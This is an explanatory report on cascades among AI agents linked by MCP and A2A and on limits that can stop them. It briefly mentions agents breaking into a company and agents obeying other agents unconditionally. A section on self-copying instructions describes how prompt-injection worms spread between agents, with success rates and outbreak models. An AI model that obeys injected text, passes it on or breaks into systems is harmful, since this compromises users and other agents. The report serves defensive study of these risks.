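# Agent interaction protocols and circuit breakers against runaway multi-agent dynamics

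## What agent protocols are and what a runaway dynamic is

Agent interaction protocols are public standards for the messages that AI agents send when they use software tools or hand work to one another. The two main ones are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect agents to tools and data sources, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025 to connect agents to one another. When agents can trigger actions in other agents with no person in between, one mistake can lead to many, and some chains of actions reinforce themselves. Stock exchanges had a similar problem with trading programs, and after the flash crash of May 2010, US regulators extended the automatic trading halts that interrupt it. Whether limits and halts can also interrupt these chains among agents depends on where they can be placed in the path of a request and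 how fast a chain grows.

Programmers have taken up both protocols quickly. MCP's main software kits are downloaded close to half a billion times a month, according to the project's release notice (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A2A reached its first stable version, 1.0, in March 2026, and in August it joined MCP at the Agentic AI Foundation, a body under the Linux Foundation. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026), more than 150 organisations back the protocol, and companies already run it in finance, supply chains and Huawei's mobile platform, where the built-in assistant hands work to agents inside other apps. Those figures come from the standards' own promoters, and a download may not lead to a working agent. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government based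 on talks with marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, found that companies seldom connect agents to one another on purpose. The main exception was programming, where one agent hands parts of a job to temporary helpers. The sample was small and dates from mid-2026, but it suggests that large groups of agents linked across companies are still uncommon.

### The path of a request

An agent is a language model together with software that runs it in a loop and lets it act through tools and messages. Reid and colleagues divide the loop into planning, acting and observing the outcome. The model only produces output, which the software turns into an action before feeding the result back to the model as new input. A request to an outside program, such as a search engine or a database, is a tool call.

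Suppose a shopkeeper tells an agent to keep coffee in stock, and the shop buys from a wholesaler that runs its own agent. The shop's software gives the model the instruction and the current stock level, and the model outputs an order for twenty cases. The software then looks up the wholesaler's agent. An A2A agent can publish an agent card, a small file at a fixed web address that lists what the agent can do, where to reach it and how callers can prove their identity. The shop's software uses the card to send the order in an A2A message.

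The wholesaler's agent may reply at once or open a task, which is a unit of delegated work with an identifier and a state. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for programmers, lists nine states. A task can be submitted, working, or waiting for more input or authorisation, and it ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. The ninth state is a technical placeholder. Unless the sender asks otherwise, the sender's call stays open until the task ends or has to wait for input or authorisation. For longer jobs, the sender can check the task at intervals, keep a stream of updates open, or provide a web address where the wholesaler's agent can send updates.

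To fill the order, the wholesaler's agent uses MCP to reach its order database. The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) calls the software that runs an agent the host. The host creates a client for each connection, and each client talks to exactly one server, a program that offers tools to the agent. When the model outputs a request for a tool, say "place_order", the client sends the server a short structured text with the method "tools/call", the tool's name and its arguments (coffee, twenty cases, Thursday). Since the protocol's release of 28 July 2026, every such request is self-contained and carries its own version number and list of capabilities, so the server doesn't need to keep a record of earlier ones. The server enters the order and returns a result, which the host passes to the model. The wholesaler's agent then marks the task as completed and sends a confirmation. The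 shop's agent reads it and continues its loop.

The shop sees little of this. A2A treats the receiving agent as opaque. The sender gets the card, the task's identifier and its state changes, but can't see the other agent's tools, memory or plans. If the wholesaler's agent had passed the order on to an importer's agent, the shop would have seen the same state, "working". The A2A project's documentation gives an example of such a chain. A customer tells a repair shop's manager agent about a rattling noise. The manager assigns the job to a mechanic agent, which runs a diagnostic scanner through MCP and then asks a parts supplier's agent, through A2A, whether a part is in stock. The customer's complaint can therefore lead to a purchase from a company the customer has never dealt with.

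### Where a limit can sit

Someone can enforce a limit at five places along this path: the model, the software that runs it, the protocol message, the gateway and the service at the end.

A limit in the model is an instruction or a trained habit, for example to place no more than ten orders a day. It is easy to add but weak, because the model interprets the instruction afresh each time it runs. According to Reid and colleagues, one of the main risks, even within a single company, is that an agent interprets an instruction differently from what the person meant. A limit in the host is more reliable. Under MCP, the host controls which connections exist, enforces security policy and handles the user's consent. Ordinary code there can count orders and refuse the eleventh, whatever the model's output. However, a shop's host has a record of only its own agent's orders, not those of other shops.

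The protocol message is the only one of the five that travels from one company to another. It can carry a task identifier, credentials, or a remaining allowance that each agent reduces before passing the task on. Such a field works only if the receiving software reads it and acts on it. A2A's request to cancel a task also depends on the receiving server, which attempts the cancellation but, under the A2A specification, does not guarantee success.

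A gateway is a server between agents and the services they call, which can inspect, count and refuse requests. Because many agents may share one, a gateway can keep a combined count that no single host has. The July 2026 release of MCP made this easier by requiring requests over the web to carry the method and the tool's name in their headers, the labelled lines at the top of a web request. The Model Context Protocol project explains that this lets a gateway or rate limiter sort and count requests without opening the body. The headers do not include the quantity ordered, so a gateway that reads only headers can count calls to "place_order" but cannot distinguish an order for twenty cases from one for twenty thousand. It also has no record of traffic that takes another route.

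The service, here the wholesaler's order system, is the last point before an order takes effect. It receives every order from every shop, including those that bypassed the gateway, and can refuse any of them. It has no information about why the orders were placed, and if there are several wholesalers, each receives only part of the total.

These places also have different owners. The shop controls its own host and its model's instructions, the wholesaler controls the order system, and either of them, or a marketplace between them, may own the gateway. Reid and colleagues base their whole analysis on this split in ownership, which puts more and more of the useful controls beyond a company's reach as its agents begin to deal with those of other companies.

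### Cascades and the reproduction number

A cascade occurs when a failure or action in one agent causes further failures or actions in others. Many cascades are short. If a planning agent passes a wrong figure to a buying agent, which passes it to an accounting agent at the end of the chain, the error stops spreading there. A runaway dynamic is a cascade that sustains or enlarges itself until something outside it stops it. This requires the chain to form a loop, so that the effects of earlier actions cause later ones.

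Reid and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which consumers' agents watch the prices of a few energy or insurance companies. When one company cuts its price slightly, a mass of agents switch to it at once. The surge leads the company to raise its price, so the agents all move to the next cheapest company, which then raises its price too. Each agent does what its user wants, but together they keep switching from seller to seller.

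The reproduction number, R, is a measure of how strongly such a loop feeds itself. It is the average number of further actions that one action triggers. Epidemiologists use the same quantity for the number of people whom one infected person infects. If a cascade starts with N actions, they trigger N × R more, those trigger N × R², and the generation after k steps has N × R^k on average. When R is below 1 the generations shrink, and the sum N + N × R + N × R² and so on comes to

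N / (1 − R).

When R is above 1, each generation is larger than the last by the same factor, so the total across generations grows without limit. When R is exactly 1, the average generation stays the same size.

Under the first formula, a cascade can be large even when R is below 1. The total is twice the initial number when R is 0.5, ten times when R is 0.9, and a hundred times when R is 0.99. A group of agents can therefore be mathematically stable and still turn a small error into a large one. When R is near 1, a slight change in how the agents react greatly changes the total.

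R is an average, so individual cascades vary. Suppose R is 1.5 and the number of actions that each action triggers follows the Poisson distribution, the usual model for independent chance events. A cascade that starts from one action then dies out by itself about 42 per cent of the time, while one that starts from ten does so about once in 6,000 tries. A single error planted in a test can therefore fade by chance even when the system is unsafe.

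R also falls over time, because each action triggers fewer new ones as warehouses fill up and accounts run empty. The formulas describe the early part of a cascade, before the space and money run out. A limit can still prevent most of the damage at that stage.

### The restocking example

In a hypothetical example, a hundred shops each have an agent that orders stock from the same wholesaler. Each order raises the wholesaler's quoted price a little. The agents treat a rising price as a reason to buy early, so each order prompts others. The cascade starts with 10 orders, and each generation of orders takes 10 seconds to raise the price and trigger the next.

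If R is 0.8, the average total is 10 / (1 − 0.8), or 50 orders, and the wave is nearly over within two minutes. If R is 1.5, the sixth generation has about 114 orders and the twelfth about 1,300, counting the first 10 orders as generation zero.

| Generation | Seconds | Orders, R = 0.8 | Total so far | Orders, R = 1.5 | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 30 | 5 | 30 | 34 | 81 |
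| 6 | 60 | 3 | 40 | 114 | 322 |
| 9 | 90 | 1 | 45 | 384 | 1,133 |
| 12 | 120 | 1 | 47 | 1,297 | 3,872 |

With R at 1.5, the size of a generation doubles about every 17 seconds. If an employee gets an alert after one minute and needs another minute to act, the shops place about 3,550 more orders in that second minute, eleven times as many as before the alert. By the twelfth generation, each agent is sending about thirteen orders every ten seconds, a rate software can easily sustain.

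In this example, the shops' agents never send messages to each other. They affect each other only through the price, and each order on its own is a valid message from an agent with permission to buy.

The trading arrangement itself is ordinary. *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?*, an IBM introduction by Caballar and Stryker, describes a shop where one agent reads stock levels through MCP and alerts a second, which places orders with suppliers' agents through A2A. A Google tutorial shows programmers how to build an agent that counts goods on a camera feed and orders more from a supplier's agent without a person's approval. Neither includes the effect of orders on prices, which closes the feedback loop.

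### Two meanings of "circuit breaker"

A circuit breaker, in the general sense, is a mechanism that automatically suspends activity when a measured quantity crosses a threshold. Programmers and stock exchanges both took the name from the electrical switch, and they use it for different things. (It is also the name of a training method that blocks harmful outputs in a language model, which is not meant here.)

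In software, a circuit breaker sits between a program and a service it calls. It counts failed calls and, when there are too many, blocks further calls for a while. It then lets one or two through as a test and resumes normal traffic if they succeed. This is meant to keep repeated requests from flooding a failing service and to save the caller a long wait. A circuit breaker usually covers one caller and one service, while the rest of the system keeps running.

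On an exchange, a circuit breaker is a rule that stops trading in one security or in the whole market once prices have moved by a set amount. It applies to every trader at once, including those who have done nothing unusual, because the price movement that triggers it results from their combined actions. Reid and colleagues use one definition for measures ranging from limits on a single agent to pauses of a whole market.

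In the restocking example, the wholesaler's system accepts, enters and confirms every order, so a software circuit breaker that counts failures would stay closed through all twelve generations and nearly 4,000 orders. A market-style breaker, set to trip on the quoted price or the total number of orders, could stop the cascade in its first minute, provided that someone can measure that total and has the power to halt all hundred shops.

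## How failures spread among interacting agents

Failures spread among agents in four main ways. Agents can keep answering one another, or keep retrying a call, without stopping. An agent can adopt another agent's mistake and build on it. A message can contain an instruction to pass the message on, so that copies spread from agent to agent. Similar agents can also react to one signal in the same way at the same time without exchanging any messages, as the shops do in the restocking example.

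These routes differ in what a safeguard can detect. A loop produces extra traffic that a gateway can count, but a mistake can spread through ordinary messages without increasing their number. When agents react similarly to a price, a safeguard has no messages between them to inspect.

### Loops of replies and retries

The software that runs an agent usually calls the model whenever a message arrives, and the model produces output each time, even if the task is finished. Suppose the wholesaler's agent confirms an order and the shop's agent sends back a thank-you. The thank-you starts the wholesaler's model again, and its polite reply starts the shop's model. Each message triggers one more, so R is 1 and the exchange continues at a steady pace. In a channel shared by six agents, where every message prompts a reply from the other five, R is 5, and the fourth round of replies to a single message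 contains 625 messages.

Software commonly repeats a failed call, and these retries multiply along a chain of agents. If a shop's agent, a wholesaler's agent and an importer's agent each try three times before giving up, one order can lead to 3 × 3 × 3, or 27, requests to the importer's database. The requests eventually stop, but they all go to a database that is already failing.

The model can also cause a loop by itself. If its input doesn't clearly record that a step is done, the model may repeat that step. If the input doesn't define when the job is finished, the model may keep checking a finished result.

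Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, measured what share of failures such behaviour accounts for. They collected 1,642 traces, which are step-by-step logs of runs, from seven software frameworks for building groups of agents. They identified fourteen types of failure by closely studying 150 traces, then used a language model to label the full collection. Step repetition was the most common type, at 15.7 per cent of failures, and failure to recognise when to stop made up another 12.4 per cent.

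The shares of all fourteen types add up to 100 per cent, so they appear to be shares of the failures found, not the chance that a run will loop. The frameworks in the study failed between 41 and 87 per cent of the time, according to *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026), a blog review of this research. The newest models in the study date from early 2025, and later ones may loop less.

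Repetition alone is also a poor warning sign. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same fourteen types to its own agents' investigations. With Gemini 3 Flash, step repetition appeared in 71 per cent of successful runs and 59 per cent of failed ones, perhaps because going back over a step is a normal part of searching. A safeguard that stopped an agent at its first repeated step would have interrupted most of the successful runs.

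It is uncertain how far these figures apply to agents that belong to different companies. Cemri and colleagues studied agents that shared one controlling program and one workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) argues that step repetition, as Cemri and colleagues define it, presupposes such a shared process and has no counterpart where each agent keeps its own records. A2A is designed for agents that keep their own records. Two such agents can still get stuck replying to each other, but the 15.7 per cent figure does not estimate how often this happens.

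### Errors that later agents build on

When one agent's output becomes another agent's input, a guess looks the same as a checked fact. If the second agent restates the guess in a longer argument, a third agent receives two statements that seem to support each other, although both come from the first agent's guess.

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted a single false claim in groups of agents and followed it from round to round. They counted an agent as having adopted the claim if its output asserted the claim or depended on it. A mention that rejected the claim did not count. They then fitted a model similar to those that epidemiologists use for infections:

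s_i(t+1) = (1 − δ) × s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) × [1 − Π(1 − β × s_j(t))]

Here s_i(t) is the probability that agent i holds the error in round t. The first term covers an agent that already held the error and kept it, where δ is the chance of dropping it in one round. The second term covers an agent that did not hold the error and picked it up from at least one of the agents j whose output it reads, where β is the chance of picking it up from any one of them. Π multiplies the factors for all those agents.

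| Arrangement | β, chance of passing the error on | δ, chance of dropping it | Final share of agents with the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised, through a hub | 0.67 | 0.000 | 100% |
| Layered | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Layered, with links inside a layer | 0.85 | 0.020 | 82% |
| Decentralised | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

The figures for δ are the most important. Once an agent had used the false claim, it hardly ever dropped it. Decentralised groups passed the error on least readily, and it built up more slowly in them, but it still reached almost every agent. In these experiments, the arrangement of the agents affected how fast the error spread more than how many agents it finally reached.

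The model also gives a condition for early growth, β × ρ > δ. The spectral radius, ρ, measures how strongly the network of who reads whom feeds back into itself. It is n − 1 for a group of n agents that all read one another. With six such agents and the values for the decentralised arrangement, β × ρ is 1.85, far above the δ of 0.025. If one agent starts with the error, the model predicts that on average 2.8 of the six will hold it after one round and 4.8 after two. A strictly one-way chain has a ρ of zero, so the condition never holds, which fits the rule that a runaway dynamic needs a loop.

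Experiments that plant an error measure how far a mistake spreads once it exists, but mistakes may be rare to begin with. In *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026), groups of six agents answered quiz questions over five rounds. Without an attack or a defence, they were right 98.6 per cent of the time, with a hallucination rate of 1.8 per cent. However, quiz questions have known answers, and agents have less to check against when they forecast a stock or make a diagnosis.

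Other evidence suggests that feedback can make systems more robust. The MAS-FIRE study (2026), as summarised by Meiklejohn, tested three frameworks by planting fifteen kinds of fault. Straight pipelines were very fragile, while designs in which agents go back over earlier work held up well, with robustness scores of 79 to 91 per cent. Yet in the model of Xie and colleagues, feedback is what allows an error to grow. The two findings are compatible if the effect depends on what agents do with work that returns to them, since they can catch a mistake in it or take a repeated false claim as confirmation.

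*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two failures among agents estimating probabilities. In a pipeline, later stages produced a confident estimate without checking that earlier stages had supplied any real evidence. In a group whose agents criticised one another's answers, the pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view. Review by other agents therefore does not guarantee that errors are corrected, especially if the reviewers have no evidence of their own.

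A more capable model may not help either. In one of the MAS-FIRE tests, the researchers told an agent to accept another agent's instructions unconditionally. The robustness score was 6.3 per cent with GPT-5 and 70.6 per cent with DeepSeek-V3, generally the weaker model. Meiklejohn attributes the gap to GPT-5 being better at following instructions, including bad ones. That is plausible, but the comparison covers only two models and one kind of fault, an instruction to obey.

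A single company can measure and reduce this kind of spread within its own systems. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) proposes testing how each agent responds to errors in its input and combining the results according to the structure of the workflow. The experiments support its predictions of which systems spread errors more strongly. Xie and colleagues built a software layer that traces each claim back through the messages and intervenes when a false one spreads. It prevented the final infection in at least 89 per cent of runs. Both methods need access to the agents or their messages. A shop that deals with a wholesaler's agent through A2A doesn't have that access to agents further along the chain.

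### Instructions that copy themselves

A language model receives its user's instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and it has no reliable way to separate them. Text in that material can therefore act as a command, a weakness known as prompt injection. If the command is to pass the text on, the agent's output carries it to the next agent, much as a computer worm spreads between machines. Unlike an inherited error, which spreads only as far as the work does, a self-copying instruction causes agents to send new messages and can carry other commands.

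Researchers first demonstrated attacks that spread from one AI agent to another in 2024. Wang and Saxena (2026) review the early examples in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*. Morris II spread through email assistants, and Prompt Infection passed between the agents of a single system. Agent Smith used one manipulated image, which spread through pairwise chats to almost all of a simulated population of up to one million agents. These demonstrations used small or simplified settings.

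In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a self-spreading attack on OpenClaw, an open-source program for running a personal agent that has more than 40,000 active installations. On an isolated network with default settings, the attack succeeded in 63 per cent of 2,250 trials across five models. It spread from agent to agent for up to five steps but weakened along the way, mainly because the models reworded the text. A second, independently developed platform was about as vulnerable. OpenClaw's existing isolation feature stopped the attack completely, but none of the public configurations that Zhang and colleagues examined had the necessary controls switched on.

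#### The branching model

Wang and Saxena use a branching process, a standard model of how a family line or an infection grows or dies out, to estimate when one compromised agent could start an outbreak. Each of its messages reaches k readers, and each reader obeys the instruction and passes it on with probability p. The reproduction number R is therefore k × p. The probability q that the chain eventually dies out is the smallest solution between 0 and 1 of

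q = (1 − p + p × q)^k.

The chain dies out, with probability q, only if each of the k readers either fails to pass the instruction on (probability 1 − p) or passes it on and starts a chain that itself dies out (probability p × q). The chance of an outbreak is 1 − q. Wang and Saxena set p to the success rates of hidden instructions against three models in the LivePI benchmark.

| Model and value of p | Fewest readers for R above 1 | Outbreak chance with 5 readers | With 10 readers | With 20 readers |
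|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, 10.7% | 10 | 0% | 14% | 85% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, 27.2% | 4 | 57% | 95% | over 99% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 29.6% | 4 | 67% | 97% | over 99% |

The number of readers matters as much as the model's resistance, because R is the number of agents that read each message multiplied by the chance that each one is fooled. Making a model ten times harder to fool doesn't lower R if each message also reaches ten times as many agents. On a forum where every agent reads every post, R is above the threshold even for the most resistant of the three models once there are more than ten agents.

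These percentages depend on a value of p that is probably too high. The benchmark counts agents that obey a hidden instruction, but an outbreak requires them to also pass it on. If only half of them did, an outbreak among Claude Opus 4.6 agents would need 19 readers instead of 10. The calculation also keeps p the same at every step, whereas the instruction in the AgentWorm experiments weakened as it travelled. It assumes that each message finds new readers, which stops being true once most of a group is infected, and that readers respond independently, although agents that run on the same model are likely to obey or ignore the same text. The table is most useful as a guide to the early phase of an attack and to how steeply the risk rises with the number of readers.

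### Similar agents reacting to one signal

As in the restocking example, agents can amplify a failure even when each one works normally. The risk is greatest when many agents use the same model and read the same data.

Some evidence suggests that agents are alike in this way. Of the fifteen published designs for trading agents that Wang and Saxena examined, twelve ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models and fourteen used news as an input. Switching to another supplier's model may help less than expected. Wang and Saxena cite a comparison of more than 350 language models in which, on one leaderboard, two models that both answered a question wrongly gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time.

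Wang and Saxena then tested how such agents would affect a market. They first measured the trading decisions of three models, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They gave each model 108 market descriptions, three times each, and had it choose whether to buy, sell or hold. Each description included a stock's recent prices, a holding of 300 shares and the profit or loss on that holding. Half also included an unconfirmed report that the company was under investigation.

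Without the report, the three models behaved differently. Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold in 89 per cent of cases when the price had fallen by 6 per cent and the holding was already at a loss. Gemini sometimes sold in that situation, but often bought after a fall if it had just acquired its shares.

The second step was a simulated market for one stock with a true value of 100 dollars, which ran for an hour in one-second steps. Each sale lowered the price a little, and the effect was up to five times as large when the price had been moving sharply. "Value traders" bought whenever the price was below 100 dollars, and bought more the further it fell. Each agent held 300 shares and made a decision every 240 seconds, the time a popular trading design took per decision in Wang and Saxena's measurements. The agents did not all decide at the same moment. They bought or sold with the probabilities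 measured in the first step, and an agent that sold placed one order for all its shares.

Ten minutes into the hour, a large seller unrelated to the agents sold 220,000 shares within five minutes. Without agents, the sale pushed the price down by 9.2 per cent, about as far as in the real crash of 2010, before it recovered. With 400 agents that followed DeepSeek's measured decisions, the deepest fall averaged 17.3 per cent over 50 runs.

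The agents deepen the crash through a feedback loop. The large seller's orders push the price down, which leaves the agents with losses. Some agents then sell, at a time when each sale moves the price more than usual. The price falls further, and agents that held their shares at the last decision sell at the next one. The 400 agents together own 120,000 shares, more than half as many as the original seller sold, so they have plenty left to sell. All of this happens without an attack on the market, a compromised agent, or any messages between agents.

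#### What drives the simulated crash

The size of the crash depends heavily on the model. With 400 agents that followed Gemini's decisions, the fall was 10.8 per cent. With Luna it stayed at 9.2 per cent, because those agents did not react to price changes. The crash therefore nearly doubled with only one of the three models. Luna's result also depended on the wording of its instructions. Wang and Saxena added a sentence describing the investor, with five types spread evenly among the agents. The momentum traders then sold as the price fell, and 400 Luna agents deepened the crash to 12.7 per cent.

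Wang and Saxena also varied the market and the agents' timing, with DeepSeek's decisions in all but the mixed group.

| Change to the simulation | Deepest fall without agents | With 400 agents |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 9.2% | 17.3% |
| Agents decide every 60 seconds | 9.2% | 35.9% |
| Each agent has its own interval, 60 to 600 seconds | 9.2% | 13.3% |
| Half as much buying by value traders | 18.4% | 31.6% |
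| Twice as much buying by value traders | 4.6% | 8.6% |
| Sales have the same effect on the price throughout | 9.2% | 13.4% |
| Equal mix of the three models | 9.2% | 12.8% |
| Each agent splits its sale into four orders | 9.2% | 11.2% |

Speed has the largest effect. Agents that decide every minute sell earlier as prices fall, before the value traders have time to buy. Spreading the sales over time makes the crash milder, whether by giving each agent a different rhythm or by making orders smaller. The agents made the crash worse under all these conditions, which suggests that the direction of the result is more reliable than its size. There is also some uncertainty because the agents' decisions in each market situation were measured from only nine answers. When Wang and Saxena resampled those answers, most of the results for 400 agents lay between 15.8 and 18.1 per cent.

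The simulated stock is also thinly traded. In a smaller test, selling 120,000 shares over ten minutes lowered its price by 2.6 per cent. Crashing a stock with more buyers would take more agents. The simulation has no human traders, who might step in to buy or, as in a real panic, withdraw.

A false report of an investigation had an even clearer effect, and all three models usually sold everything when they read it. By itself the report lowered the simulated price by 0.1 per cent, but with 400 agents it caused a fall of about 9.6 per cent and a crash in every run. The models agreed far more in their response to this shared text than in their responses to prices. To check that the stored probabilities were realistic, Wang and Saxena had Luna make the decisions live, with prices its own agents had already moved. With 200 agents, the market crashed in nine of ten runs, the same as with the stored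 probabilities.

The same kind of collapse can happen without a language model. In another test, a simple rule automatically sold an agent's shares at a loss of 3 per cent, a common way to protect one investor. When all the agents had this rule, each wave of sales pushed more of them past the 3 per cent mark, and 400 of 450 shocks ended with the price down by more than half.

### Evidence from deployed systems

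The measurements above come from benchmark tasks, isolated networks and simulations. The best documented real case of a shared reaction involved older trading programs. In April 2013, someone hijacked the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report. Automated systems traded on it before anyone had checked it, and according to Wang and Saxena, $136 billion in market value disappeared within minutes. Those programs did not use language models, so the case confirms the mechanism but does not show how today's agents would behave.

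Language model errors have also spread outside the laboratory, though often through people. Lawyers have copied court cases that a chatbot had invented into their filings, where other lawyers and their software can pick them up. Large groups of agents have also caused harm. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face in July 2026, though that attack grew out of a test.

Nobody has a reliable figure for how common such cascades are in ordinary use. Wang and Saxena found no study that measures how much a compromised agent moves a market in which other agents trade. They also note that developers publish little about the safety of the agents they deploy, and that there is no shared system for classifying reports of agent failures. Without one, an incident in which five agents repeat a false figure may be recorded as a single wrong answer, or not recorded at all.

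Reid and colleagues found that companies still seldom connect their agents to one another on purpose, which limits how many cascades could have happened so far. But failures can spread between agents in the same market without such a connection. By September 2026, the broker Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 accounts in which agents trade. In a version of the simulated market five times as deep, 1,500 agents were enough for a false report to cause a crash in every run. That is about 1 per cent of Robinhood's total, but to cause such a crash they would all have to hold the same stock and follow the same model's decisions.

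## Rate limits, budgets and depth limits

A rate limit caps the number of requests a server accepts in a period. A budget caps the total calls, money or computation a task may use, and a depth limit caps how many times agents may pass a task on. All three work by counting, so they don't depend on anyone judging whether a message is true or an order is sensible, and they still hold when a model has been misled. But they also restrict useful orders along with harmful ones.

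### The token bucket

A common design for a rate limiter is the token bucket. The limiter keeps a counter, or "bucket", for each caller that holds at most B tokens. These tokens are units of permission, unrelated to access tokens or the pieces of text that language models process. The counter rises by r tokens a second until it reaches B. Each request uses one token, and the limiter refuses a request if no whole token is left.

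In any period of length t, a caller can therefore make at most

B + r × t

requests. The bucket holds no more than B tokens when the period starts, the limiter adds no more than r × t during it, and each request costs one.

The refill rate r limits the long-run rate, and B limits the size of a burst. Suppose the coffee wholesaler allows each shop's agent 6 orders a minute. With a B of 1, the agent can place one order every ten seconds. With a B of 6, an agent that has been idle for a minute can place six orders at once and up to six more over the next minute. A large B suits a shop that sends its whole weekly order at once, but it also lets the first burst of a cascade through.

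The limiter also needs a reliable way to identify callers. MCP's July 2026 release removed sessions, so a server can no longer count requests per session. Every request carries the client's name, but the client supplies that name itself, so it is safer to count by access credentials. The Model Context Protocol project explains that the release also lets any copy of a server answer any request without shared storage, but a rate limiter still needs shared storage to keep a single count across copies. If the wholesaler runs four copies of its server and each keeps its own count, a cap of 6 orders a minute can let through 24.

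### What the protocols require

On paper, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is stricter than A2A. *Tools*, the part of its July 2026 specification that covers tool calls, requires servers to apply rate limits. It doesn't set a figure or specify whether to count by agent, user or tool, so even a limit of a million calls a minute would comply.

Under A2A, agents "should" limit the rate of all operations and return a suitable error when a caller exceeds the limit. "Should" means that an agent can make exceptions for good reasons and still comply with the specification. A2A gives no figures for the limits, and agents may set different ones for different operations or classes of user. An agent may show authenticated callers an extended agent card that includes its rate limits and quotas, which would help them pace their requests. A2A also recommends that agents monitor for unusual patterns, such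 as the rapid creation of tasks.

| | MCP, version of 28 July 2026 | A2A, version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limits | Servers must limit tool calls; no figure | Agents should limit all operations; no figure |
| Interval for checking on a task | The server can suggest one | None |
| Budget carried with a task | None | None |
| Depth counter carried with a task | None | None |

Neither protocol's tasks have a field for the remaining budget or for the number of agents that have already passed the task on. Two companies can agree to add these fields, because A2A messages have room for extra data. But A2A software should ignore fields it doesn't recognise, so the limits would have no effect on an agent outside the agreement. An agent can mark such an addition as required on its card and refuse callers that don't support it, but a caller has no equivalent way to make another agent apply the limits.

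MCP's suggested polling interval is the closest thing to a limit that is passed along with a task. *Tasks Extension* (Chang and McCaffrey, 2026) defines an optional MCP feature for long jobs. The server answers a tool call with a task identifier, and the client checks on the task until it ends. The server can suggest how long to wait between checks, which is 5,000 milliseconds in the paper's examples. It can also change the interval while the task runs. Clients should respect the interval, and servers may limit clients that check more often.

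If 100 agents are each waiting for one task, they make 1,200 checks a minute at a five-second interval and 200 at a thirty-second interval. A busy server can therefore cut most of this traffic by lengthening the interval. This does not affect how many tasks the agents create. In the restocking example, it would reduce enquiries about orders but not the number of orders.

### Counting at a gateway

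Because MCP requests now carry the tool's name in their headers, a gateway can keep a small bucket for "place_order" and a much larger one for price checks. A client might try to evade the order limit by labelling an order as a price check. The mislabelled order would pass the gateway but fail at the wholesaler's server, because MCP requires a server that reads the body of a request to reject it if the headers don't match.

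The standard headers leave out the quantity ordered, but the wholesaler can add it. A server can mark one of a tool's inputs so that clients copy its value into a separate header. If the wholesaler marks the number of cases, the gateway can deduct twenty units for an order of twenty cases and refuse an order of twenty thousand. Marking only works for text, whole numbers and yes-or-no values, so a price would have to be in cents. Clients that don't connect over the web may ignore the marking.

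Some commercial gateways apply budgets to A2A traffic. API7's *Rate Limits and Budgets* describes a gateway that, once a caller's budget runs out, rejects the caller's messages before they reach the receiving agent. MuleSoft's *A2A v1 Token Based Rate Limit Policy* counts the tokens in requests and replies, and blocks a caller that exceeds its allowance until the current time window ends.

These budgets are hard to relate to real costs because an A2A reply has no standard field for the computation the receiving agent used. API7's gateway estimates the amount of text and records the cost as zero, so A2A calls alone would presumably never use up a dollar budget. MuleSoft's policy measures message length, so it counts an order for twenty thousand cases as barely larger than an order for twenty.

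Applying one budget to a whole chain of agents would require a way to tell which calls belong together. Ghumare points out that a request may cross A2A, a gateway and several MCP servers, with separate monitoring at each layer. The change list for MCP's July release (Model Context Protocol (2026)) includes a convention for carrying trace identifiers, which are labels that can stay the same as a request passes from one program to the next. If every agent copied the label, a company could count all the calls in a chain against one budget, but an agent that dropped or replaced it would start a new count.

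### The restocking example with a cap and a budget

Suppose the wholesaler in the restocking example gives each of the hundred agents a bucket that holds one token and refills at 6 tokens a minute. Together, the agents can then place 600 orders a minute, or 100 in each ten-second generation.

With R at 1.5, the sixth generation would have had 114 orders, so the cap takes effect after about a minute. From then on, each generation of 100 orders prompts 150 more, of which the wholesaler accepts 100. The cap has in effect reduced R to 1. The total keeps growing, but by 100 orders per generation instead of by an increasing number. After an hour, the agents have placed about 35,700 orders.

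A budget of 20 orders per agent ends the cascade at 2,000 orders. The table gives the total number of accepted orders, assuming that orders are spread evenly among the agents and that agents drop any order the wholesaler refuses.

| Time since the first orders | No limit | Cap of 6 a minute per agent | Budget of 20 per agent | Cap and budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 322 | 308 | 322 | 308 |
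| 2 minutes | 3,872 | 908 | 2,000 | 908 |
| 4 minutes | about 505,000 | 2,108 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

The cap and the budget complement each other. With the budget alone, the agents place all 2,000 orders in under two minutes, probably before anyone reacts. With both, they take almost four minutes. In the second minute, while an employee is responding to the alert, they place 600 more orders, compared with about 3,550 when there is no limit.

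If each bucket holds 6 tokens instead of 1, the cap takes effect after 90 seconds rather than 60, and the agents place 500 more orders before then. If R is 0.8, none of these limits has any effect, because the wave never exceeds ten orders in a generation.

The right limits are hard to choose. The wholesaler would set each shop's cap by what one busy shop needs, but the damage depends on the number of shops. To hold the total to 100 orders a minute, it would have to limit each shop to one, which may be too few on an ordinary morning. Adding a token bucket shared by all the shops would control the total, but a few agents caught in a cascade could use up the tokens and leave none for shops that only need milk.

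A budget also needs a rule for when it renews. If each agent gets 20 new orders every day, the shops can place 2,000 orders a day for as long as the rising price prompts them to. A budget that renews automatically is therefore a slow rate limit. A cascade ends permanently only if a person has to approve the renewal or the cause is gone by the time the budget renews.

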